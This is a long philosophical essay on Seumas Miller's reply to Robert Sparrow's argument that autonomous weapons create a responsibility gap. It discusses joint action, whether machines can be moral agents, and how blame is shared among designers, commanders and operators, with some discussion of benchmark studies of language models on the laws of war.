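# Seumas Miller on autonomous weapons, human control and collective responsibility

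## Sparrow's argument that no one is responsible, and Miller's reply in outline

Seumas Miller, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, writes on the ethics of armed force, institutions and technology. An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that finds and attacks targets without a person directing it. Miller argues that when such a weapon kills people wrongfully, the people who design, deploy and operate it share the responsibility. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, had argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that once weapons become autonomous enough, no one can justly be held responsible for what they do, and that using them in war is therefore wrong. Philosophers call a situation in which no one can justly be held responsible a responsibility gap.

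Miller also holds posts at Oxford and TU Delft, and HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, credits him with more than 250 articles and 22 books. His writings on this subject begin with *Collective Responsibility for the Robopocalypse* (2015), a chapter in a volume on the ethics of "super soldiers". *Shooting to Kill* (2016), his book on killing by police and soldiers, ends with a chapter on autonomous weapons. *Robots, Institutional Roles and Collective Ends* (2023) and *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (published online in December 2024) are about whether robots can hold roles in institutions. In April 2025 he wrote a policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government set up. Much of its text reappears in Miller (2025),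 a longer article published that October in *Ethics and Information Technology*.

### Autonomous weapons and the limits on force

Miller defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a weapon that, once people have programmed and activated it, can locate, identify, track and destroy human and other targets without further intervention by a human operator. He calls this definition loose. It covers the Samsung sentry robot in the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea, which Miller describes as able to track and identify people and fire its machine guns at them on its own. Some systems can also "learn", meaning that they adjust their own internal states as conditions around them change, which makes their behaviour harder to predict.

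These weapons are commonly sorted by what the human operator can still do. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot deliver lethal force unless the operator decides that it should. Miller's example is the American Predator drone. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without such a decision, but the operator can override it. Miller imagines a warship whose anti-aircraft system is fighting off a squadron too large for the crew to handle unaided. With a human out of the loop, no one can override the weapon once it is activated. The closest real case he mentions is the Kargu-2 drone, which, according to a United Nations report, attacked members of the Libyan National Army in 2020 without human intervention, though he does not say whether an operator could have called it off.

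Miller's use of the word "autonomous" is a little confusing. Strictly, he reserves it for out-of-the-loop weapons, yet he also writes of LAWS with a human in or on the loop. He does so because he separates a weapon's design from its use. A weapon may be capable of running entirely by itself while its commander chooses a mode in which an operator must approve each attack.

Just-war theory, the main tradition of moral thought about war, limits what an armed force may do once fighting has begun, whichever mode a commander chooses. The principle of discrimination forbids deliberately targeting civilians. Proportionality requires that harm to civilians not be excessive relative to what is at stake militarily. Military necessity requires that force serve a real military need.

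### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

Sparrow asks us to imagine that an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled their wish to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine acted with full knowledge of the situation and the likely consequences. It also had reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. Sparrow allows in a note that talk of "reasons" may only be an observer's way of describing a complex calculation, and adds that ordinary military objectives, such as preserving friendly forces and attacking enemy morale, could lead a machine to this result. A human pilot who did the same thing would face a war crimes charge,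 and Sparrow asks who should face it here.

Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially civilian deaths. His main reason is respect for the enemy. Even in war, the least we owe the people we kill is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision, or that others could rightly hold someone to it. Without that, Sparrow writes, we "treat our enemy like vermin". The relatives of the dead also have a claim to know who was responsible and why they did it. His other reasons are more practical. Courts could not prosecute war crimes if they could not identify the culprits, and a rule like discrimination assumes there is a person whose conduct it governs.

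This condition allows for accidents in war and for some deaths for which nobody is to blame. Sparrow objects to weapons whose nature makes such deaths typical. He finds part of the same wrong in anti-personnel mines and weapons of mass destruction, because their users do not decide who in particular dies. With weapons of mass destruction, it is still natural to blame the user, who should have expected civilian deaths, and there is no other plausible candidate. Sparrow warns that neither may be true of an autonomous weapon.

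He then looks for someone to blame, beginning with the programmers. It is fair to hold them responsible if they were negligent. But if they told the military that the system might sometimes attack the wrong target, Sparrow thinks that whoever sends it into battle anyway has accepted responsibility. A deeper difficulty is that the weapon can learn from its own experience, so it may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. This possibility is part of what it means to call the system autonomous. Past a certain point, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

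That points to the officer who ordered the weapon's use, which is the answer armed forces themselves prefer. Artillery offers a good precedent. When a shell lands off target, responsibility stays with the commanding officer, who accepted that risk in deciding to fire. Sparrow concedes that the comparison may be close enough if a weapon's autonomy consists only in its being unpredictable. But he argues that autonomy must involve something else, because militaries want "smart" weapons in the expectation that they will hit the right targets more reliably, which would be odd if more autonomy simply meant less predictability. He argues that these weapons are distinctive because they choose their targets, so an officer's orders influence what the machine does but do not determine it. The more this is the case, the stronger the charge that punishing the officer means punishing someone for a decision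 he or she did not control.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that it makes sense to hold something responsible only if we can sensibly imagine punishing it, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it. None of this would count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that called for human sympathy, so that people would owe it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow does not believe that machines will ever meet this standard. If they did, they would be moral persons whose deaths mattered as much as those of human soldiers, so there would be little point in sending them to war to spare those soldiers.

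Sparrow argues that a machine can be autonomous enough to relieve its commander of responsibility without being autonomous enough to bear any itself, and he compares such machines to child soldiers. Children in combat make real decisions, and the adults who give them orders do not fully control them. Yet they do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to be fit for punishment. Reliability has little to do with the problem, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to become, like child soldiers, something between tools and full moral agents, and to remain so for the foreseeable future. An army could stipulate that the commander answers for whatever the weapon does, but it would then meet its obligation to the enemy by risking a grave injustice to its own officer.

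Sparrow admits that keeping a human in the loop would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubts that this can last. Some kinds of combat, especially in the air, are becoming too fast for human decisions, and the communications link between a weapon and its operator is an obvious target. Once one country fields weapons that work without oversight, others will have a strong incentive to do the same. He also thinks a version of the problem remains even when a human approves an attack, since a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe may be acting on the computer's mistake.

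### Where Miller disagrees

Sparrow's argument can be put in seven steps. Miller cites Sparrow's paper when he denies that there is a moral gap, but he does not discuss the argument in detail. The marks below therefore show where Miller's own position commits him to disagree.

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
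2. The candidates for responsibility are the people who designed or programmed the weapon, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. Once a weapon is autonomous enough, it is unjust to hold designers or programmers responsible for its choices (negligence aside), because they could neither control nor predict them. *Miller rejects this.*
4. It is likewise unjust to hold the officer responsible, because the officer's orders did not determine those choices. *Miller rejects this.*
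5. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible, because no one can punish it.
6. So there is no one whom it is just to hold responsible. *Miller rejects this.*
7. So it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Miller agrees with Sparrow on the fifth step, holding that machines can be neither responsible nor punishable, and he cites a later paper of Sparrow's to support the claim that robots are not moral agents. He does not dispute the first step either. He would add politicians, manufacturers, operators and the analysts who identify targets to the list in the second. This matters because Sparrow tests the candidates for responsibility one at a time, although he concedes in a note that other people can share some responsibility for what an autonomous agent brings about. As for the conclusion, Miller too wants a ban on out-of-the-loop weapons, but his reasons concern human control.

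Sparrow and Miller disagree about whether a machine's autonomy takes responsibility away from people. Sparrow thinks it does, because an autonomous agent's actions originate in that agent and reflect its own ends, which makes the agent, in some sense, their author. The machine in his argument therefore has internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and it can revise its beliefs based on experience. He takes this possibility seriously to see what follows, but is agnostic about how far any actual weapon has such autonomy. When Miller calls a weapon autonomous, he means only that it runs without further human intervention. He notes that human autonomy seems to require a capacity to choose one's ultimate ends, and he thinks robots get theirs from the people who program them.

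Miller's basic reply is that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for unjust harm caused by LAWS if they deployed the weapons when they knew, or should have known, that the results would be unpredictable and might include massive loss of life. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information are jointly responsible with them. In the October article Miller also appeals to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution where people know little about the harm a technology may do. He argues that military leaders who ignore it are, other things being equal, responsible for the bad outcomes. His example is a weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one and destroys it, with no human controller able to step in.

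The words "should have known" mean a commander cannot escape blame by failing to ask how the weapon behaves. Miller also reverses Sparrow's first point about programmers. Sparrow argues that makers who know the weapon's limits and disclose them pass responsibility to the buyer, but Miller argues that this knowledge gives the makers a share of it.

Miller's reply seems right about the weapons that Sparrow had in view in 2007, and Sparrow would largely agree, since he regards existing systems as comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. It is less clear whether the reply deals with the case of the surrendering soldiers. A commander who knew that the aircraft might do something unforeseen is responsible for taking that risk, and plausibly for the resulting deaths. But it does not follow that he is responsible for a decision to kill prisoners, which he did not make and may have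 expressly forbidden. Miller can say that no one made such a decision, because a machine cannot decide anything in the relevant sense. His reply then depends on his view of what machines are, and a reader who accepts Sparrow's premise that a machine could make such decisions will not find it sufficient.

In April 2025 Miller wrote that "there is not a moral responsibility gap", but by October he had put "arguably" in front of the claim. He gives no reason for the change, and the argument that follows is almost word for word the same. In both texts he allows that there may be a legal gap, where the law makes no one liable for a harm even though someone is morally to blame for it. He thinks institutions can potentially close such gaps by redesigning military roles and their duties. A moral gap of the sort Sparrow describes would be harder to close, because if the commander is not to blame for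 what the machine did, a law that makes the commander liable causes the injustice to officers that Sparrow warns about.

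## Why Miller holds that machines cannot be moral agents

Miller can deny that anyone decided to kill Sparrow's surrendering soldiers only if a machine cannot make such a decision. He argues most fully that it cannot in his December 2024 article on robots and institutional roles. He begins by saying that robots are not conscious, feel neither pleasure nor pain, and do not care about anyone or anything, including themselves. By "care" he means an attitude that combines moral beliefs, intentions and emotions and moves someone to act. In his view, a robot can lift a hospital patient onto a bed without being able to care about the patient.

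He then argues that robots cannot recognise moral properties, such as innocence, justice or a person's rights, so they cannot act for moral reasons and therefore cannot be morally responsible for what they do. The step from not caring to not recognising seems to me the weakest part of this argument. A cruel guard may know that a prisoner is innocent and not care. Miller suggests that beings without moral emotions cannot make genuine moral judgements, but he qualifies the claim with "arguably" and does not develop it.

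Miller borrows Immanuel Kant's distinction between complying with a rule and acting for its sake. Suppose a sentry robot holds its fire because its software classifies a farmer as unarmed, while a soldier holds his fire because killing the farmer would be wrong. Both comply with the rule against killing civilians, but on Miller's view only the soldier does so because it is a moral rule. The two may usually behave alike, but because the soldier knows what the rule is for, he has some chance of noticing when it does not fit the case.

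### Bipeds, weapons and uniforms

Miller also holds that moral properties do not reduce to physical ones, so that no combination of shape, clothing and movement amounts to being innocent. He treats this as a premise and does not defend it at length. Since a weapon's sensors detect only physical features, its programmers need what he calls a non-moral proxy, a detectable feature that stands in for the moral property.

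His example starts with the principle "Do not intentionally kill morally innocent human beings". A programmer might turn this into a rule against firing at any biped unless it is armed and wearing a particular uniform. Miller accepts that this could work fairly well in a conventional war, because international law requires combatants to identify themselves by what they wear. But under this rule the machine could never fire at a terrorist in ordinary clothes, even one who is about to shoot. If the programmer removes the uniform condition, the machine may kill a farmer who carries a rifle to guard his animals, and it still could not fire at a terrorist who has left his gun at home.

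Machine learning might find subtler signs, but Miller doubts that it would find reliable ones. There are too few terrorists and spies to supply the data. Any pattern also describes their past behaviour, which they may change because they know what their enemy is looking for. The dependable patterns, such as soldiers wearing uniforms or drivers keeping to the left, exist because people follow a known convention, so no one needs AI to discover them. In his October 2025 article, Miller adds that a system which gets better at sparing civilians has only come to follow better proxies, without learning anything about morality.

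In the same article, Miller infers from the irreducibility of moral properties that there is probably no robust correlation between them and any proxy. This does not follow, because a property can be irreducible to physical facts and still leave good physical evidence. Human soldiers cannot see innocence either, and have to judge it from what people wear, do and say. Miller's point about fighters who hide their identity is much stronger, though human soldiers face that difficulty too.

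### Five obstacles to programming the laws of war

Unreliable proxies are the first of five obstacles Miller sees to machines complying with the laws of war. The second is that moral considerations often conflict, and no clear rule settles which should take priority. *Machine Learning, Ethics and Law* (Miller 2019) describes a soldier who wants to advance to help a comrade under heavy fire when his platoon needs to retreat to avoid heavy losses. Someone has to weigh these aims in the particular circumstances, and sometimes the right decision is to set a clear rule aside.

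Third, the principles of discrimination, proportionality and military necessity depend on one another. Miller reads discrimination as forbidding unnecessary risks to civilians as well as deliberate attacks on them. Whether a risk is unnecessary depends on what is militarily necessary, and whether the resulting harm is proportionate depends on how important the military aim is. A programmer therefore cannot write a self-contained rule for each principle.

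The fourth obstacle is that considerations from outside an engagement can change what is right within it. Precise rules need a sharply defined setting, such as one firefight or one air strike. But suppose a commander can win a battle either by bombing from the air or by taking ground more slowly. Bombing may kill more civilians now, yet win so decisively that fewer die in later battles, so the right choice depends on the rest of the war. Finally, the principles are general, and what they require changes with the context. Under proportionality, a police officer in peacetime must show more restraint than a soldier in battle. Miller considers adding higher-level rules to govern the others, but thinks the same problems would recur at a higher level of complexity.

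Miller uses chess to explain why computers' success at games should not reassure us. Chess has one unchanging board, pieces that cannot reproduce, exact rules, a finite set of possible moves and a precise definition of winning. Winning in war is indefinite, because the aim may be to drive out an invader or to devastate the enemy's cities, and leaders often settle which only as the war goes on. Military necessity is therefore indefinite too, since an action is militarily necessary only in relation to winning.

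There is also no good equivalent of the records from which a computer can learn chess. Past wars differed greatly in their weapons and aims, and some armies applied the principle of discrimination far more diligently than others. Researchers would have to decide which past actions had complied with the law, so the machine would reflect their moral judgements. Miller cites Israel's use of AI for targeting in Gaza as an example of machines reflecting the judgements of a few people. He believes these systems apply a very permissive version of proportionality, which puts tens of civilians at extreme risk for each person targeted.

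MacIntosh (2017), by contrast, argues that much of human law and morality consists in trying to discipline ourselves to follow rules, and that programmers could build the same rules into a machine. Miller's examples are a good reply if the rules have to be precise and written in advance. They are less effective against a system that learns from many cases without anyone stating a rule, which has to be judged by how well it performs.

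### Why a machine cannot be a combatant

Miller distinguishes organisational roles, which are sets of tasks, from institutional roles, which also carry rights and duties. He allows that robots might fill simple organisational roles, such as moving furniture around a warehouse. The role of combatant is different because many of its rights and duties are moral. A combatant has a right to kill enemy soldiers even when he is not defending himself, such as when he ambushes them. A robot has no moral rights or duties, so it has no right to kill and cannot be a combatant, even if it does much of a soldier's work.

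The same argument applies to military authority. An officer can order a soldier to act, and the soldier can later be asked to justify what he did. People can control a robot, but it cannot justify its actions to anyone. Miller thinks it would be extremely dangerous to give such a machine a role involving moral decisions by granting it legal rights and duties.

He also denies that a robot can be criminally liable. Criminal liability, as he understands it, requires *mens rea*, or a guilty mind, and a robot has no intentions. Intentions belong to a web of beliefs and desires that the person who has them can become conscious of. A robot has only functional states, which he compares to those of the human immune system as it responds to what it detects. Miller also agrees with Sparrow that no one can punish a robot.

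One objection is that the law already treats corporations as persons, although a corporation has no consciousness of its own. Miller replies that a corporation is partly made up of human beings, and that their actions constitute what it does. When a company illegally dumps waste, some of its people have decided to dump it and others have driven the trucks. A robot's makers and users, however, are not parts of the robot. A legislature could still declare robots to be legal persons, but on Miller's view a robot would have no human members whom the law could hold responsible.

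### Arkin's case that robots could behave better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He points out that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. It could have better sensors and combine information faster than a person, and it would feel no fear or anger. It could also avoid the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to their expectations, which people believe contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their violations.

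Arkin thinks human conduct in war is a low standard for machines to meet. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines who served in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Fewer than half (47% of soldiers and 38% of marines) thought noncombatants were owed dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat every noncombatant as an insurgent.

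These figures show that soldiers often fall short, but not that robots would do better. Arkin lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. Miller compares machines with commanders and combatants who are professionally competent and morally responsible. Such people behave better than the soldiers in the survey, and an army choosing between a robot and its actual soldiers would want to know how those soldiers behave.

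Still, Arkin's argument does not conflict with Miller's main conclusion that machines are not moral agents. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin accepts that these machines lack moral agency and that a human must always bear responsibility for their use. He thinks they could outperform soldiers without having full human moral faculties. If Arkin is right, Miller would have to give up his claim that proxies are unlikely to match good human judgement, and with it one of his reasons for wanting human operators in control.

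Miller and Arkin also disagree less about performance than it first appears. Arkin has in mind narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states, where Miller expects uniforms to be a good proxy. Arkin does not propose these systems for current conflicts, which he describes as typically counterinsurgencies.

### Whether a robot could deserve punishment

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the claim that machines cannot be moral agents. It concerns future robots, which would have to learn from their mistakes because human behaviour is too varied for fixed rules. They could learn partly from being blamed. The essay uses "machine guilt" for an internal state that represents a wrong action and its seriousness, and causes the robot to revise how it evaluates such actions. A robot could have this state without feeling anything.

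The essay argues that such a robot would be morally responsible within the area people had trained it for, because it would deserve blame. Blame is meant to mark an action as wrong and get the wrongdoer to acknowledge this, and the robot could respond to both. Disabling or destroying it could also serve some purposes of human punishment, such as deterrence, education and restoring trust. The essay concedes that punishment in the strict sense requires harm, so it calls this substitute "punishment*".

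Miller could reply that machine guilt is just another functional state, and that the revisions it causes only improve the robot's proxies. The disagreement is over whether responding to blame in the right way is enough for responsibility, or whether one must also understand why the action was wrong. I think the essay makes a better case for building robots that people can correct than for holding robots responsible. It admits that designers could make a robot that revises itself as soon as it is told it did wrong, without any punishment. Such a revision looks a lot like fixing a fault. It is also hard to believe that disabling a machine that feels nothing would give the relatives of the dead what Sparrow thinks they deserve.

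### Evidence from current AI systems

In the December 2024 article, Miller limits his analysis to existing robots because no one can test claims about future ones. He says they lack general intelligence and can perform only specialised tasks, under precise rules and in restricted settings. Yet he also makes claims about the future. He calls robots "constitutively unable" to perform morally significant joint actions, and in October 2025 he wrote that AI-enabled robots will probably never find correlations good enough to mimic sound human judgement in war.

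The description of specialised machines does not fit today's large language models, which can discuss a moral dilemma and draft a battle plan without being built specifically for either. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. Experts in military law turned legal principles into checklists, which three language models used to grade the answers. The share of legally compliant recommendations ranged from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Less compliant models also tended to identify fewer of the applicable legal constraints. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of violations.

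Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 0.93 out of 1 for the tactical quality of its decisions in wars between states, but 0.81 in insurgencies, where fighters often wear no uniform. Miller would predict a drop, although this one is modest. One clear limit of the study is that all three grading models were among the nine tested. Li and colleagues also compared the models with one another, not with human officers, so the results cannot settle Arkin's claim. The models read written descriptions of the battlefield, so the study did not test whether a weapon's sensors could tell a fighter from a civilian.

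*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) bears more directly on whether machines can recognise moral considerations. Leading models and people each wrote rubrics for assessing moral analyses of particular cases. The models' rubrics captured 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones, and contained at least 2.26 times as many unique, morally relevant considerations. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) hid the relevant facts among irrelevant detail and found that several models were significantly worse than humans at picking them out. This second test is closer to what a soldier faces, though it used older models.

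Miller could say that these systems imitate moral reasoning they do not understand, a possibility that researchers who study language models also take seriously. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for the right reasons). None of these experiments shows that a model is conscious, cares about anyone or acts for the sake of a moral principle, so they do not refute Miller's argument about agency. But if a system can identify most of the relevant considerations without recognising them in Miller's sense, we can infer little from its lack of recognition about how well it will perform. To establish whether a particular weapon would obey the laws of war, we would then have to test it in the conditions where an army means to use it and compare its performance with that of human soldiers.

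## How Miller shares responsibility among designers, commanders and operators

If a machine cannot be morally responsible for a killing, Miller has to show which people are responsible, and for what. In his October 2025 article, he distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility belongs to anything that brings something about, including volcanoes and robots. Moral responsibility is for actions and outcomes that matter morally, and only human beings have it. Institutional responsibility, which includes legal responsibility, comes with a role, such as commander or drone operator. A sentry robot that shoots a farmer is only causally responsible for his death.

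Miller also distinguishes prospective responsibility, for what someone is to do, from retrospective responsibility, for what someone has done or failed to do. An operator whose job is to watch for civilians is prospectively responsible for doing so. If he does not, he is retrospectively responsible for the failure. People can be responsible without being to blame, since they are also responsible for things they did well or could not reasonably have done better.

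### Lifting a piano together

Miller explains shared responsibility through a theory of joint action that he has defended since 1992. His December 2024 article uses the example of two people lifting a piano onto a truck. Each intentionally lifts one end to get the piano onto the truck, but only because he believes the other is lifting too, and he would stop if the other stopped. Both beliefs are true, and each person knows how the other's lifting depends on his own.

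Miller calls getting the piano onto the truck a collective end. Each person has it as his own aim, but only because the other does too. By contrast, two soldiers who notice the same hostile drone and both shoot at it would not have a collective end. They would want the same result, but either could destroy the drone alone and would try to do so whatever the other did, so their shooting would not be a joint action.

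Miller holds that a collective end exists only in the minds of individuals, so no group mind is needed to explain what they do. He rejects John Searle's view that people who act together have "we-intentions", which cannot be broken down into what each of them individually intends, and Margaret Gilbert's view that the group itself has such attitudes. On Miller's account, there is also no group over and above its members to bear moral responsibility. Each person is responsible for his own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the outcome.

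Miller describes larger undertakings as layers of joint action. In his example of a cybersecurity department, one team gathers intelligence about threats, another responds to attacks and another repairs the system. Each team performs its own joint action, and together the teams perform a further one, stopping the attack. He treats the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki similarly, counting the scientists and engineers who built the bomb as participants, along with President Truman, the planners and the aircrews.

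For Miller, weapon designers can share responsibility for a killing by acting jointly with the operator toward a collective end. The scientists who built the atomic bomb knew roughly what it was for, but a programmer who writes image-recognition software for general sale may not know that an army will use it. It is hard to see what collective end he shares with a drone operator years later. Miller also holds designers responsible on the ground that they knew how unpredictable the weapon was. This second ground covers more designers, but it does not require joint action with the operator, and Miller does not clearly separate it from the first.

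### The drone crew

Miller's main military example is a drone strike. A soldier on the ground reports that a man some distance away is digging, apparently to lay a bomb. A drone sends close-up images from several angles, which are far more reliable than the soldier's sighting. Analysts in the drone crew correctly judge that the man is a terrorist laying a bomb. Their commander orders the operator to fire, and the operator kills the man.

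Each person is responsible for his own part. The soldier is responsible for his report, the commander for accepting the analysts' judgement and giving the order, and the operator, once authorised, for hitting the target. The analysts are jointly responsible for identifying the target correctly. Miller calls their work an epistemic action, meaning one that aims at knowledge, and the operator's action "kinetic". All of them, including the soldier, are jointly morally responsible for killing the man. Miller thinks they presumably deserve praise, because they saved innocent lives.

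Institutional responsibility may be distributed differently. An army's rules might hold only the commander responsible for the death, since he accepted the analysts' findings and gave the order. Miller leaves open whether such rules are adequate, but denies that an order removes the moral responsibility of those who carry it out. The analysts owe their commander an independent judgement, and the operator freely chooses to fire and should not do so if the attack would be unlawful. Miller allows that an operator's moral responsibility may still be diminished.

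The example is easy because everything goes right. If the crew had instead killed a farmer repairing a pipe, they would not have achieved their collective end. In a simplified version of the case, Miller describes that end as killing the man if and only if they know he is laying a bomb. Their responsibility for the farmer's death therefore could not come simply from having aimed at it together. It would have to come from something they knew or should have known, such as that the images were too blurred to rely on. The theory of joint action identifies who took part, but whether they are to blame for a mistake depends on ordinary questions about care and foresight.

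### When machines replace the analyst and the operator

The simplified version has only two people, whom Miller calls Analyst and Operator. Operator will not fire unless Analyst confirms that the man is laying a bomb, and Analyst would not send that confirmation without expecting Operator to act on it. Each has the end of killing the man if he is laying a bomb, and neither would have this end if the other did not.

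Miller then imagines that both are robots. The robot that fires still depends on the robot that identifies the target. But the identifying robot would classify the man the same way whether or not the other one fired, so the dependence goes only one way. Each robot has its own programmed goal, and neither has the collective end that the two people had. Miller concludes that this is not a joint action, or even a genuinely joint "doing", his word for what machines do instead of acting.

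He also describes a weapon that fires only if two robots both pull the trigger. If each will pull only once the other has, neither can start. Giving one robot control over the other would break the deadlock, but the robots would then no longer be acting jointly. People can resolve such a deadlock by negotiating as equals.

Neither argument is convincing as it stands. An engineer could make the dependence mutual by programming the identifying robot to report a target only when the other robot is ready to fire, and could break the deadlock with a countdown. In December 2024, Miller accepted that two robots could lift a piano together, each adjusting to the other, with neither in charge. He needs to rely instead on his more basic claim that robots neither choose their ultimate ends nor act for moral reasons. If that claim is right, even two perfectly coordinated robots would share no responsibility.

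Replacing the crew also changes what the remaining people have done together. The commander and the mission planners jointly decided to deploy the robots, but no one looked at this particular man and decided to kill him, which is what troubles Sparrow.

### Designing roles and punishing units

Miller proposes redesigning military roles to close the gaps that remain. An institution can attach a duty to a role, so that whoever takes on the role also takes on the duty. People who fail in that duty may face discipline, civil liability or, in some cases, criminal punishment. Miller writes in his April 2025 policy note that these institutional responsibilities partly reflect moral responsibilities people already had, but to some extent also create new ones.

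Suppose a weapon's software changes after every mission, and no one is assigned to check whether it can still tell a rifle from a rake. If it kills a farmer, the programmer, the commander and the operator may each say truthfully that checking was not their job. The army could create a post whose holder must test every update and can ground the weapon. If the weapon then kills another farmer, investigators can ask whether that officer did the work properly.

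This remedy applies only to later cases, so it does nothing about the first death. It also works only if the officer has enough time, knowledge and authority. If no available test could reveal the fault, the new duty would only make it easier to find a scapegoat. Miller partly answers this objection by saying that both roles and technology must enable people to exercise their moral judgement responsibly. Punishing people who cannot do so is unfair, even if their job description includes the duty.

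In October 2025, Miller added that the law might hold a whole military unit or institution criminally liable for a very bad outcome that its members jointly produced. He bases this liability on the members' joint moral responsibility, not on a group mind. For this purpose, the unit could be limited to those who were culpably responsible. It might include people who made very small contributions, people whose actions would not normally be crimes, and people who failed to stop or report others.

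The punishment would depend largely on how serious the outcome was, for example on how many people a weapon killed after escaping human control. It could also vary with each person's contribution, so that, other things being equal, commanders would be punished more than their subordinates. Miller does not say what form the punishment would take, and some forms, such as fining or disbanding a unit, would be hard to confine to its culpable members.

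### Taking Sparrow's candidates together

Sparrow tested his candidates for blame one at a time, which can make a shared failure easy to miss. Suppose the designers know that a weapon sometimes mistakes long tools for rifles, but not where the army will use it. The commander knows that farmers are working nearby, but hasn't heard of the fault. Neither had enough information to predict a farmer's death, but they could have predicted it by talking to each other. If they should have talked, they are jointly responsible for the omission.

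However, sharing responsibility cannot create foresight or control that nobody had. If everyone involved could not have anticipated what the weapon would do even by pooling their knowledge, treating more people as potentially responsible does not help.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, challenges Sparrow's principle that no one else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. He argues that soldiers fight for the ends of a political community, and that they always share responsibility in war with their commanders. He discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who joined others from his platoon in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl. Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. At an earlier mental health screening, he had said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, yet the army kept him on duty. Schieman argues that Green's chain of command shares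 the blame, but that Green is no less guilty as a result.

If Green's own free choice did not clear his commanders, it is hard to see why the choice of a machine, which is much less of an agent, should clear them. This is a good argument against Sparrow's general principle. But Green's commanders were at fault because they ignored plenty of warning, so the comparison works for an army that keeps using a weapon after reports of dangerous behaviour and is much weaker for one whose weapon passed every reasonable test.

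How often that will happen is disputed. Wood (2024), replying to an article by Isaac Taylor on collective responsibility and AI, argues that in almost all cases some human will obviously be responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows. This supports Miller's view of most cases, but it leaves open how much of what follows a person can be blamed for when the weapon does something no one expected.

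### Harm that no one could have foreseen

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard thinks that even these unexpected harms pose no special problem. If a weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. If it is not, the people involved are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident. That leaves a gap between what caused the death and who is morally responsible for it, but Robillard considers this gap harmless, as it would be if a conventional weapon malfunctioned unforeseeably.

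Miller would rule out the first possibility but can accept the rest. Sparrow would reject the choice between agent and non-agent, as his comparison with child soldiers shows. He also does not object to the occasional accident, and one harmless gap does not show that a long series of them would be harmless.

Yet after a weapon has killed civilians in several unexpected ways, its users can foresee that it will probably do so again, even if they cannot say when or how. They can no longer call the next death a genuine accident. This supports Miller's position, but the first few deaths are harder for him to account for than the later ones.

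A further difficulty arises when the risk was worth taking. A commander might use a carefully tested weapon because it kills fewer civilians than the alternatives, only for it to kill a family in a way no one predicted. Under Miller's distinction, the commander could be responsible for the deaths without being to blame for them. He would owe the relatives an explanation of his decision, which is part of what Sparrow thinks they are due. But Sparrow ties responsibility to whether punishment could be justified, and punishing this commander would be unjust. The dispute is partly about whether it is enough for someone to answer for a death when no one deserves to be punished for it.

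### Small contributions that are not wrong in themselves

Other deaths may result from many decisions, each of them reasonable. Patrick Taylor Smith gives an example in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022). Defence consultants showed him computer simulations that they use to test battlefield tactics and that indirectly influence what equipment the armed forces buy. The simulations contained no civilians. The consultants left the laws of war to others, and each consultant's contribution was too remote from any killing for people to hold them personally responsible in the usual way.

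Miller could say that the consultants and their clients jointly failed to ask how the equipment would affect civilians. If they should have asked, each bears some responsibility, however small their part. But if each did all that anyone could reasonably expect, no member is culpable, so Miller cannot hold the group culpable either. His remedy would be to give someone a duty to include civilians in future simulations.

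Even when some people are at fault, holding them responsible can be difficult in practice. A reader commenting on Robillard's essay points out that so many people may be involved between the programming of a weapon and a death that it is very hard to identify whom to judge, or to decide whether to judge them individually or together. Miller's theory explains what it would mean for them to share responsibility, but a court would still need records of what each of them knew and did.

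### Three other ways of assigning responsibility

No one seems to have published a direct reply to Miller's account so far, but other philosophers have given competing answers to the question of who is responsible.

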